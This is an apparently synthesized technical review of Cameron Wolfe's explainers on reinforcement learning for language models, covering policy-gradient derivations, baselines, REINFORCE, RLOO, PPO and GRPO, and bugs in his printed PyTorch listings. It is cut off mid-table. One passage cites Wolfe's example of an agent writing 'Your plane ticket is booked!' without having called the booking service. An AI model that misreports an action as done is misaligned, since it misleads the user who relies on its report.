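# Cameron R. Wolfe's explainers on policy gradients and reinforcement learning for language models

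## The posts, and why Wolfe teaches reinforcement learning before RLHF

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use RL after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The best-known use of RL in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare texts that the model has generated, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

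Cameron R. Wolfe, who holds a doctorate in deep learning and works as a research scientist at Netflix, explains such methods in his newsletter Deep (Learning) Focus. He writes for practitioners who know supervised learning, in which every training input comes with a correct output to imitate, and who have mostly kept away from RL. His main posts on the subject are these:

- *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 25 September 2023: the vocabulary, and an older algorithm named Q-learning.
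- *Policy Gradients: The Foundation of RLHF*, autumn 2023: the family of methods that RLHF uses, which adjust a model's probabilities directly.
- *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO): The Key to LLM Alignment*, autumn 2023: the algorithm with which OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.
- *REINFORCE: Easy Online RL for LLMs*, 29 September 2025: a much simpler policy gradient method from 1992, and its variant REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).
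- *PPO for LLMs: A Guide for Normal People*, 27 October 2025: the 2023 material on PPO, redone for language models.
- *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, 24 November 2025: a relative of PPO that developers use mostly to train reasoning models.
- A long guide to RL for language models, published between May and August 2026, in which Wolfe goes from first principles to the current variants of GRPO.

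The guide largely synthesizes the earlier posts and outside textbooks, as Wolfe says at its start. He had suggested the idea late in 2025, when he told readers of the GRPO post that he was "currently burned out on RL" and might end with one big reference post (the reply is unsigned but evidently his). The 2023 PPO post now opens with a note directing readers to the newer version. "Basics" has no such note, so readers who start the series there will still encounter its mistakes.

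### The argument for the prerequisites

Suppose a model has written a paragraph and an annotator gives it 7 out of 10. Supervised training needs a text to imitate, or at least a loss that a computer can differentiate with respect to the model's weights. The score doesn't provide a text to imitate, and it can't be differentiated because it comes from a person's judgement. Wolfe bases his case for RL on the fact that an RL algorithm needs only the score, so developers can train on any judgement of a text that they can turn into a number, including judgements of helpfulness, honesty or correct tool use.

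Wolfe's argument needs one correction to fit RLHF as developers practise it. During training, the scores come from a reward model, which is a neural network and can be differentiated. The gradient is blocked between the two networks, where the language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. That draw has no useful derivative, because a small change to a weight either leaves the token the same or switches it to a different one, with nothing in between. Wolfe's conclusion therefore holds, but for a different reason from the one he stresses. His original reason, that the scorer can't be differentiated, also applies to a use he did not discuss in 2023. Developers now train many models on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on generated code, and a test suite, like a human annotator, can't be differentiated.

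The other half of Wolfe's case is that people avoid RL out of habit. He writes in "Basics" that practitioners, himself included, "avoid reinforcement learning due to a simple lack of understanding", and in the second post he calls this an implicit bias against a useful tool. He also quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 2, many of whom initially preferred supervised annotation because its signal is denser, but then found RL highly effective for its cost. In the third post he concedes that preference data is expensive and that RL can need a great deal of data. He considers both fair reasons to avoid RL, but not unfamiliarity. At its strongest, the argument is that a choice between supervised training and RL is worth something only if the person choosing understands both, and that most people choosing in 2023 understood only one.

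In these posts, RL is meant to produce "alignment", which Wolfe's PPO post defines narrowly as a model's "ability to generate text that aligns with the desires of a human user". Developers pick criteria (follow instructions, avoid harmful output, avoid making things up, be interesting) and fine-tune the model until its output meets them, first on example answers and then with RLHF. Alignment in this sense is a stage of training with a measurable target. Wolfe's argument for RL doesn't address the wider sense that writers on AI safety often use, which is whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, including when no one is scoring it.

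An obvious objection to teaching RL first is that direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from human preferences without any RL. DPO takes pairs of completions to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The texts are fixed in advance, so the loss is an ordinary differentiable function of the model's probabilities. Training involves no sampling, no separate reward model and no policy gradient. Wolfe published his own explainer on DPO on 28 July 2025, two months before his post on REINFORCE, and described it in the subtitle as a way to do alignment "with limited hardware and minimal complexity".

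DPO seriously weakens the 2023 argument. It uses human judgement as a label marking which of two texts is better, and training doesn't require differentiating that label. The fact that human scores have no gradient therefore shows only that a model needs RL, or some substitute, to learn from scores on text it has just generated, not that learning from human preferences requires RL. One crude substitute is to generate many completions and fine-tune the model on those with the best scores.

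Wolfe's later posts rest on a different argument, and probably a better one. In the REINFORCE post, he grants that PPO keeps four copies of the model in memory, can be unstable and has many settings to tune, but he argues for a simpler RL algorithm rather than a retreat to DPO. In the 2026 guide, he justifies using RL by saying that studies consistently find that models do better when they train on fresh completions of their own than on a fixed dataset, especially on hard tasks where the starting model rarely produces a good answer. He adds that methods that refresh the data only occasionally recover much of the benefit. His case for RL is now about performance, which experiments can support or refute, rather than what is mathematically possible. A reader who wants to understand RLHF needs the prerequisites regardless, but someone with one graphics card and a file of preference pairs could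 reasonably start with DPO.

### The vocabulary, on a grid and in a sentence

To introduce the terms, Wolfe uses a grid of two rows and three columns in "Basics". An agent starts on one square and has to reach another. Reaching the goal earns +10, and every visit to a red square costs 10. The agent's current square is the *state*. A move up, down, left or right is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and the *transition function* determines which state follows. The *reward* is the number that the environment hands back after an action. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted:

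$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return over the trajectories it produces.

Suppose the start is at the bottom left, the red square at the bottom middle and the goal at the bottom right. The direct route takes two moves and collects −10 and then +10, for an undiscounted return of 0. The detour through the top row takes four moves and collects +10 only on the last, for a return of 10. With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from zero, the detour is still better, returning 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 against −10 + 9 = −1 for the direct route. But its first three moves earn nothing, so the learning algorithm has to work out that they deserve some of the credit for the reward on the fourth. Wolfe describes this delay in reward as typical of problems that people solve with RL.

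The same terms apply to text. For example, the prompt might be "Name a prime number" and the completion might have three tokens: "Seven", a full stop, and the marker that ends the model's turn.

| Term | On the grid | In the three-token completion |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's square, as a vector with a 1 in one of six places | The prompt plus the tokens generated so far |
| Action | One of four moves | The next token |
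| Policy | A small network that turns the square into four probabilities | The language model, which turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary |
| Transition | Moves the agent one square and keeps it inside the grid | Appends the chosen token to the text |
| Reward | +10, −10 or 0 after each move | 0, then 0, then the reward model's score, say 0.8 |
| Return | The sum of the rewards along the path | 0.8 |

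The mapping is sound, but it shows that language is an unusual case of reinforcement learning. The policy is already competent from pretraining, and the environment does almost nothing except append tokens. Only the last step carries a reward, unless the developers add rewards for intermediate steps. Wolfe notes in the 2026 guide that developers often turn off discounting by setting γ to 1, because they reward the whole completion and have no reason to make it finish sooner.

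### One decision or many

In "Basics", Wolfe treats every token as an action and the completion as a path through many states. He doesn't discuss whether this is worth doing when the only reward comes at the end. This token-level framing is formally a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the REINFORCE post two years later, he also presents the completion-level framing, or bandit. The name comes from the contextual bandit of probability theory, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. Here the prompt is the situation and the entire completion is the single action.

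Both framings work for a language model because the probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives "Seven" a probability of 0.5, then the full stop 0.8 and the end marker 0.9, the completion has a probability of 0.36. We can treat it as three actions, or as one action with a probability of 0.36 and a reward of 0.8.

The choice often matters less than the two names suggest. The logarithm of 0.36 is the sum of the logarithms of the three token probabilities, so both framings lead to the same gradient if every token carries the same weight in the update. The gradients differ when tokens carry different weights. This happens when developers penalize each token separately for drifting from the starting model (the KL penalty) and credit it only with the rewards that follow it, or when they train a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each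 position in the text. In the 2026 guide, Wolfe describes the distinction as a matter of how credit reaches individual tokens.

In 2025, Wolfe assigned REINFORCE and RLOO to the completion-level framing and PPO to the token-level one. A year later, he described these pairings as merely common practice and printed a token-level version of REINFORCE next to the usual one. He describes GRPO as a mixture: it computes one score per completion, relative to other completions of the same prompt, and then applies that score to every token in a token-level loss. The later account is right because the framing is a choice about how to write the problem down, while the 2025 wording makes it sound like a property of each algorithm.

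### The detour through Q-learning

Roughly the second half of "Basics" is about Q-learning, which RLHF doesn't use. Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action, 24 cells for the grid, and fills it with estimates of the return that follows from each move. After a move from state *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the algorithm corrects the relevant cell:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

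The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In an example with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, every table entry starts at zero. When the agent steps down from the top right corner onto the goal, the entry for that move rises to 5. The next time the agent moves right into the corner, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, although the move earned no reward. Repeated updates spread the goal's value back to earlier moves, one square at a time.

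The table is impractical for text because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token continuations of a single prompt. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. Wolfe spends the rest of the post on this method, ending with the Atari games on which Google DeepMind demonstrated it.

A pretrained language model already outputs a probability for each next token, so it is already a policy. A policy gradient method adjusts those probabilities directly, whereas with Q-learning the network would first have to learn to output expected returns. This explains why RLHF uses policy gradients better than Wolfe's 2023 series does. In the PPO post, he faults deep Q-learning for doing badly when actions are continuous, like the torque on a robot's joint, but tokens are discrete, so the objection doesn't apply to language models.

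Wolfe's 2026 guide drops the section on Q-learning and keeps only the Q function, which it uses to define the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state). The guide goes from the vocabulary to the two framings and then to policy gradients. This route to RLHF is shorter and loses little except an early look at bootstrapping, which corrects one estimate using the next. Readers of the guide first meet the idea in PPO, a much harder algorithm than Q-learning, where most implementations compute advantages in a similar way.

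### Errors in the 2023 posts, and one from 2025

Some statements in the 2023 series are wrong or imprecise, and a beginner has no way to notice. For example, Wolfe writes in "Basics" that the states and actions of a Markov decision process have discrete values. That is true of the grid and of tokens but not of Markov decision processes in general, and he contradicts it two posts later when he discusses continuous actions. The error is harmless for a reader interested only in language models.

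He also uses "experience replay" to mean gathering data for a Q network. The term refers to the next step, in which the algorithm stores past transitions in a memory and trains on random samples from it. This lets it use each transition more than once and keeps consecutive, nearly identical steps from dominating a batch. Wolfe describes the sampling correctly a paragraph later, so his explanation is mostly right even though he misapplies the term. His remark that the memory keeps everything is also inaccurate, since the Atari system he cites kept only a fixed number of the most recent transitions.

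His comparison of the target network with knowledge distillation is more misleading. Deep Q-learning uses a second network to compute the value towards which the first one trains. Wolfe classes this as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. But the target network is just an older copy of the first network, held fixed for a while so that the target doesn't shift at every update. It isn't stronger than the newer copy and has nothing extra to teach it. His other comparison, with the "mean teacher" method, is much closer, because the teacher there is a running average of the student's own weights.

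The mistake most relevant to RLHF is in the second post, where Wolfe lists trust region policy optimization (TRPO) with PPO among the algorithms commonly used to fine-tune language models. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, puts a hard limit on how far each update may move the policy. Enforcing that limit takes second-order approximations and a line search, which are awkward at the size of a language model. Wolfe names no language model trained with TRPO, and his next post correctly presents PPO alone as the standard choice for RLHF.

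Wolfe makes a later error in the REINFORCE post, where he writes that "there is no transition function in this setup" because it is completely deterministic. A deterministic transition function is still a function. It takes the text and a token and returns the longer text with probability 1. He corrects this in the 2026 guide by simply calling the function deterministic, and adds that transitions still matter in some settings, such as agents.

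That addition matters in practice for agents, meaning language models that call tools such as a terminal or a booking service and read what comes back. The tool's output enters the text, but the model didn't choose those tokens, and the same command can return different things on different days. Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models* (2026) that developers therefore usually leave the environment's tokens out of the RL loss and train only on the ones the model generated. The state is also no longer just the text so far. Wolfe gives the case of a model that writes "Your plane ticket is booked!" without having called the booking service, so there is no ticket in the database. The mapping from grid to completion assumes that everything important is in the text, but for an agent much of it is elsewhere, and the model sees it only through what its tools return.

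## The mathematics: the policy gradient and its baselines

In either framing, developers train the model by gradient ascent. They compute the gradient of the expected return with respect to the model's parameters, θ, and move the parameters a small step in that direction. The random draw of each token can't be differentiated, so the policy gradient method differentiates the probability the model assigns to what it wrote. That probability is a smooth function of θ.

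### The derivation

Let p_θ(τ) be the probability that the policy produces the trajectory τ. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability, which Wolfe writes as an integral:

$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For text the integral is really a sum, since completions are discrete, but the steps are the same. The derivation treats the return of a given trajectory as a fixed number, so the gradient acts only on the probability:

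$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

This is correct but can't yet be estimated by running the model, because ∇p_θ is not a probability distribution and nobody can sample from it. The log-derivative trick fixes that. By the chain rule, ∇log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

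The probability is back in front, so the integral is again an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. The next step is to write out that probability. A trajectory begins in a state drawn from some starting distribution d₀ (for a language model, a prompt from the dataset), and then the policy and the transition function P take turns:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\;\pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots$$

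The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms log d₀ and log P don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Because P drops out of the gradient, developers can train an agent that uses a booking service's replies without knowing how the service works. For the same reason, they leave the service's tokens out of the loss, since P rather than the policy determines the probabilities of those tokens.

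The last step replaces the expectation with an average over N sampled trajectories:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

In the 2023 post, Wolfe writes out the integral, the product and the sample average, but he goes from the product to the final gradient in one sentence and links to a full derivation. That sentence covers the log-derivative trick and the vanishing terms, probably the two steps a newcomer would find hardest to fill in. He works through both steps in the 2025 post and again in the 2026 guide, where he also states the trick as a formula.

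### When the two framings agree

Suppose a completion y to a prompt x has a single outcome reward R, with no discount. At every token, the rewards still to come add up to R. Suppose also that the developers subtract the same baseline b at every token. The token-level estimate is then

$$\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = (R - b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

because the log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The right-hand side is the completion-level estimate. The two are equal for every sample and not merely on average, so under these conditions a switch of framing can't make training better or worse. If an experiment finds a difference, it has to come from something else that changed at the same time.

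A discount changes how much of the final reward R each token gets credit for. With γ = 0.9 and three tokens, the first gets credit for 0.81R, the second for 0.9R and the last for R.

### Reward-to-go, and why a baseline does no harm

The basic formula weights each action by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the action. Reward-to-go counts only the rewards from that action onwards. For a language model with one outcome reward, the two give the same weights, but they differ once developers add a KL penalty at each token. Suppose the score is 0.8 and the penalties change the rewards of three tokens by −0.02, +0.01 and −0.03 (a change can be positive because the usual single-sample estimate of the KL divergence can have either sign). The basic formula gives every token a weight of 0.76, while reward-to-go gives them 0.76, 0.78 and 0.77.

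Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does. Take any quantity b that has the same value whichever action the policy picks in state s. Its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

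The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and the effect of a constant weight on all of them cancels out. A reward that arrived before the action is already fixed when the policy acts, so it meets the condition. Wolfe calls this result the expected grad-log-prob (EGLP) lemma and relies on it in 2023, 2025 and 2026 without working through the proof. A reader commenting on the 2023 post asked what he meant by variants that keep the "desired expectation" of the gradient, and the answer is in these two lines of algebra.

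The lemma also justifies treating a KL-penalized reward as a constant in the derivation, as Wolfe tells readers of the guide to do. With the penalty included, the return depends on θ because the penalty contains the policy's own log-probability. Differentiating the penalty adds a term proportional to the average of ∇log p_θ(τ), which is zero by the same argument.

### How much variance a baseline removes

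Training would follow the expected gradient if it had unlimited samples. With few samples, the spread of the gradient estimates also matters, and Wolfe's statements about that spread are less reliable.

Suppose a model can give only two completions to a prompt, with rewards of 10 and 8. One parameter, a logit, sets the probability p of the first completion, currently 0.9. The expected reward is 8 + 2p, and the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the true gradient is 0.18. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for the first completion and −0.9 for the second. A one-sample estimate multiplies the sampled completion's log-probability gradient by its reward minus the baseline.

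| Baseline | Estimate after the first completion | Estimate after the second | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −7.20 | 6.05 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 10.80 | 12.53 |
| 9.8, the value function | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.23 |
| 9, halfway between the rewards | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 8.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Every row averages to 0.18, as the lemma implies. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes about 187 samples without a baseline and about seven with the value function as the baseline. However, a baseline of 20 doubles the variance, so Wolfe's statement that baselines "can be shown to reduce the variance" applies only to well-chosen baselines.

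His stronger claim in the same post is that the advantage "yields the lowest-variance policy gradient". The advantage is what remains after subtracting the value function, so this would make 9.8 the best baseline in the table. It comes third. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the baseline that does minimize the variance. Writing g for the gradient of the log-probability, it is, for a single decision,

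$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

This is an average of the rewards in which completions with large gradients count for more. The second completion is rare, but its gradient is nine times as large, or 81 times when squared, so the best baseline lies close to its reward of 8. With two actions, the formula reduces to weighting each reward by the *other* action's probability, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Greensmith and colleagues also proved that any other baseline adds variance in proportion to its squared distance from the best one. In the example, the variance is 0.09(b − 8.2)². They found that the average return is a good choice when the squared gradient is nearly independent of the return, but here the two are strongly related.

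Wolfe may have taken the claim from a source that hedged it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method most PPO implementations use to estimate advantages. Schulman and colleagues wrote that the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance", offered an intuition for it, and referred readers to Greensmith and colleagues for the rigorous analysis. Nathan Lambert also drops the "almost" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he credits an accurately computed advantage with the "lowest possible theoretical variance". In *Lecture 3* of the accompanying course, he rates its variance "Lowest" on one slide and "Low (with good V)" on another.

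In the 2026 guide, Wolfe says that the advantage "substantially reduces" variance, and later that it gives one of the lowest-variance estimates. Both claims usually hold, but neither is guaranteed. If we lower both rewards in the example by 8.2, to 1.8 and −0.2, the estimate without a baseline has zero variance. The value function is now 1.6, and subtracting it raises the variance back to 0.23.

Reward-to-go has the same weakness. Wolfe says in the 2023 post that it reduces variance, and it usually does, but it can also raise the variance. If every trajectory earns −10 on its first step and +10 on its second, whatever the policy does, the total return is always 0, so the basic estimate is exactly 0, which is the true gradient. Reward-to-go drops the −10 that acted as a perfect baseline for the second action, so that action gets a weight of 10 and the estimate becomes noisy.

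The value function is still a reasonable choice of baseline. The baseline that minimizes variance depends on the squared gradient of each completion, which an ordinary training step doesn't compute separately. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) noted that this baseline differs from the mean reward and is harder to estimate. He also reported that it gave only a slight gain in speed in simulations by Peter Dayan.

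### What a baseline may depend on

The 2025 post has a stricter rule than it needs. Wolfe writes there that baselines "must only depend on the state", and then teaches two methods whose baselines depend on other completions. One is REINFORCE with an average of observed rewards. The other is RLOO, which samples K completions to the same prompt and gives each one the mean reward of the rest as its baseline:

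$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the baselines are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the advantages are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. These baselines change from one batch to the next even for the same prompt, so they are not functions of the state.

These baselines are still valid because the model samples the completions independently. The rewards of the others don't depend on which completion it drew this time, so the proof above still holds. In the guide, Wolfe corrects the rule to say that the baseline must not depend on the action, and uses this to explain why RLOO is unbiased. Williams set the same requirement in 1992, when he required the baseline to be conditionally independent of the unit's output, given the unit's weights and input. Schulman and colleagues likewise allow the baseline to depend on every state and action sampled before the current action.

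In the two-completion example, RLOO with K = 2 does nearly as well as the exact value function. The two samples are the same completion 82% of the time, which makes the estimate 0, and otherwise the estimate is 1. Its variance is about 0.15, compared with 0.12 for two samples with the exact value function and 3.03 for two samples with no baseline. RLOO does this without a critic, but it has to sample a second completion.

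A plain batch mean breaks the rule, because each completion's own reward is part of its baseline. Wolfe points this out in a footnote to the guide and says that it biases the gradient. He is right, but the bias is mild. Write gᵢ for the gradient of completion i's log-probability. With N independent samples and one completion per prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j R_j\Big)g_i\right] = \mathbb{E}[R_i g_i] - \frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}[R_i g_i] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\nabla J$$

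The terms with j ≠ i vanish by the lemma, leaving only the sample's own reward. The expected gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 1/N. This shrinks it by half for two samples, but by only 0.2% for 512. A larger learning rate makes up for the difference.

For K completions to one prompt, the RLOO advantage is the difference between the reward and the group mean, multiplied by the same factor, K/(K − 1). In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the mean gives −1, 0 and 1, and multiplying by 3/2 gives the RLOO values. GRPO in its standard form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because this divisor differs between prompts, dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, as Lambert explains.

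### Which algorithm is REINFORCE?

Wolfe has changed his definition of REINFORCE twice. In 2023, he uses the name for the plain estimator from the derivation, with the whole return as the weight and no baseline. In 2025, he writes that REINFORCE "specifically uses the average of rewards" as a baseline. In 2026, he treats both the baseline and the completion-level framing as optional and defines REINFORCE as estimating the policy gradient from sampled trajectories, which all its versions do.

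The last account is closest to the original. Williams defined a class of algorithms that change each weight by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

where α is a learning rate, r the reward, b a baseline and e the derivative of the log-probability of the output with respect to that weight. He treated b = 0 as one case and a running average of past rewards as another, and noted that the average must leave out the current reward. He also covered episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, for which the update sums e over the steps. That is the token-level form with an outcome reward, 33 years before Wolfe's post presented the completion-level framing as characteristic. Williams even sketched the idea behind reward-to-go, though he left out the details.

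Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which Wolfe lists among his resources, uses the terms differently. There, "REINFORCE" is the version without a baseline, which weights the gradient at each step by the return from that step onwards, and "REINFORCE with baseline" is an extension, so a reader who moves between these texts has to check the formula each time.

Wolfe has also changed what he means by "vanilla policy gradient". In 2023 he used the name only for the version with the advantage function, and in 2026 he uses it for the plain version with the return. In the 2025 post, he derives the plain gradient under that heading but later says that the name refers to the advantage version.

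### Beside Spinning Up and Lambert's book

*Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course that Joshua Achiam wrote at OpenAI in 2018, covers the mathematics in more depth than Wolfe's 2023 post, which quotes it repeatedly. Achiam derives the gradient from a short list of facts, proves the EGLP lemma, and gives a separate proof for reward-to-go. He also says that the value function reduces variance *empirically*, which is more careful than Wolfe's 2025 wording. But he wrote for people training agents in simulated environments, so readers have to work out for themselves what a state or an action is when the policy generates text.

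Chapter 6 of Lambert's book is the closest match to Wolfe's 2026 guide, which draws on it openly. The two are about equally complete in deriving the basic gradient, but Lambert also justifies the log-derivative trick line by line. He derives in full the K/(K − 1) factor that relates RLOO to the group-mean baseline, while Wolfe mentions only that RLOO equals some variants of GRPO up to a constant. Both the chapter and a footnote in Wolfe's guide state without proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Lambert proves this on the slides of his third lecture.

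## The code: what the printed programs compute

Developers write a program that computes a single number, the loss, and use PyTorch, the library most of them use to train neural networks, to differentiate it, so they don't have to work out the gradient of a log-probability by hand. In 2023, Wolfe linked to an outside implementation of this step. From September 2025 onwards, he prints short PyTorch programs in the posts themselves. These show which quantities belong to a token and which to a completion, and readers can check the code against the derivation.

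### How a loss yields a policy gradient

PyTorch records every operation on the numbers that it has to differentiate. A call to `backward()` then applies the chain rule back through that record. For one sampled completion y with advantage A, the loss is

$$L = -A\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If A is a constant, the gradient of L is −A∇log π, which is the policy gradient estimate with its sign reversed. The optimizer subtracts the gradient, so the step goes in the right direction. Wolfe explains this construction in the 2026 guide, and it helps make sense of PPO and GRPO, which were introduced as objectives rather than gradients.

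*Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the Hugging Face blog post from which Wolfe adapted his code, includes a small example. A model chooses among four tokens with logits of 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the second has a probability of 0.475. If the model draws that token and the advantage A is 1, the gradient of A log π is about +0.525 for its logit and −0.175 for each of the others. The PPO loss gives the same four numbers as long as the model hasn't changed since it drew the token.

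If A itself depends on the model's parameters, the product rule adds a term:

$$\nabla L = -A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_\theta\,\nabla A$$

The second term has no counterpart in the policy gradient, so programmers remove it with `detach()`, which keeps a number's value but cuts the number out of PyTorch's record. In *Lecture 4* of his course, Lambert gives the rule as "don't backpropagate through the advantage computation", and in *Q&A 2* he calls the advantage "a detached scalar".

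The rule is easy to break when the reward contains a KL penalty, because the penalty is computed from the model's own log-probabilities. The original GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term, so the gradient has to flow through it. Detaching the penalty there would stop it from affecting the update.

### The REINFORCE listing, with its own numbers

The program in the September 2025 post has two completions of three tokens each. Wolfe sets the weight of the KL penalty to 0.1 and estimates the divergence as the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. Both estimates happen to be negative, so the penalty slightly raises both rewards.

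| | Completion 1 | Completion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −22.9 | −20.0 |
| Reward model's score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward after the KL penalty | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| Advantage, with a baseline of 0.835 | +0.285 | −0.285 |
| Intended gradient of the loss, per token | −0.1425 | +0.1425 |
| Gradient from the printed code, per token | −1.2875 | −0.8575 |

The last two rows are calculations from the printed code. The loss averages over two completions, so the intended gradient is minus half the advantage. A descent step should raise the log-probabilities of the first completion and lower those of the second. But Wolfe detaches only the baseline, not the KL penalty, so each token's log-probability also changes the advantage, at a rate of −0.1. The product rule multiplies that rate by the completion's total log-probability. The second completion's gradient becomes −½(−0.285 + 0.1 × 20.0)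 = −0.8575, which has the wrong sign, so the step raises the probability of the worse completion too.

Running the program doesn't reveal the fault, because detaching changes no values, and the loss is about 0.413 either way. In his footnotes, Wolfe explains that `loss.backward()` computes the gradient and credits the Hugging Face post, but he doesn't warn about the attached term. Writing `advantage.detach()` in the line that computes the loss would fix the fault.

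The listing's numbers exaggerate the effect, because the model would draw a token with a log-probability of −12.3 only about once in 220,000 tries. But the sign flips for the second completion whenever its total log-probability is below −2.85, and ordinary completions of a few dozen tokens easily fall below that.

In a real model, the probabilities of all completions sum to 1, so they can't all rise together. The extra term pushes each sampled completion up by 0.1 times its negative log-probability, which favours the rare ones. Averaged over many samples, with β for the penalty's weight, this comes to

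$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\beta\,\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right] = \beta\,\nabla H(\pi_\theta)$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. On average, then, the fault is an unintended bonus for varied output. It also adds a lot of noise. A 100-token completion with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token gets an extra weight of 5, which would swamp an advantage of 0.285.

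This is consistent with the earlier result that the KL penalty's own gradient averages to zero. In the loss, the program multiplies that gradient by the log-probability, and the product doesn't average to zero.

The RLOO listing has the same fault. For the first of its three prompts, the worst completion has an advantage of −1.415 but an extra weight of 2.29, so the step raises its probability. For the third prompt, where the tokens are far more probable, the worst completion has an advantage of −1.745 and an extra weight of only 0.41, so its probability still falls.

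Wolfe's source, a Hugging Face example, has a different error. It computes the same log-probability differences for the first completion but adds them to the score, which rewards drift instead of penalizing it. Wolfe corrected the sign. The missing `detach()` had no effect in the original because the numbers are plain constants and the example stops before any backward pass. The omission became an error when Wolfe marked the log-probabilities as needing gradients and added a backward pass.

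### The actor-critic listing

Earlier in the same post, Wolfe prints pseudocode for a method with a critic. This program does detach the critic's values before computing the advantage, but it takes the logarithm of the whole output distribution instead of selecting the log-probability of the sampled token. It then multiplies the result, which has one number for every vocabulary token at every position, by an advantage with only one number per position. At realistic sizes these shapes are incompatible, so PyTorch would raise an error.

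It is better for the program to fail with a shape error than to run and train the model wrongly. If someone fixed the shapes by giving the advantage an extra dimension and summing over the vocabulary, the program would run, but a positive advantage would push the model towards giving all tokens equal probability, whichever token it had sampled. The right fix is to use `gather` to look up the sampled token's entry. The code also needs a shift by one position, because a language model's output at each position predicts the next token.

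Another problem with the critic's loss is that it includes padding. Programs pad short completions to the length of the longest one in the batch and use a mask to ignore the padding, but Wolfe applies the mask only to the policy's loss and adds the critic's loss afterwards. If a completion has 10 tokens and 90 positions of padding, the program adds up 100 squared errors and divides by 10. Lambert lists losses computed outside the mask among common silent bugs, where training runs normally but the model learns the wrong thing.

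### Dividing by length

The listing also divides each completion's loss by its number of tokens. The derivation doesn't, because the log-probability of a completion is a sum over tokens and not an average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere:

| Completion | Weight per token, derivation | Weight per token, listing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 tokens | +0.5 | +0.05 |
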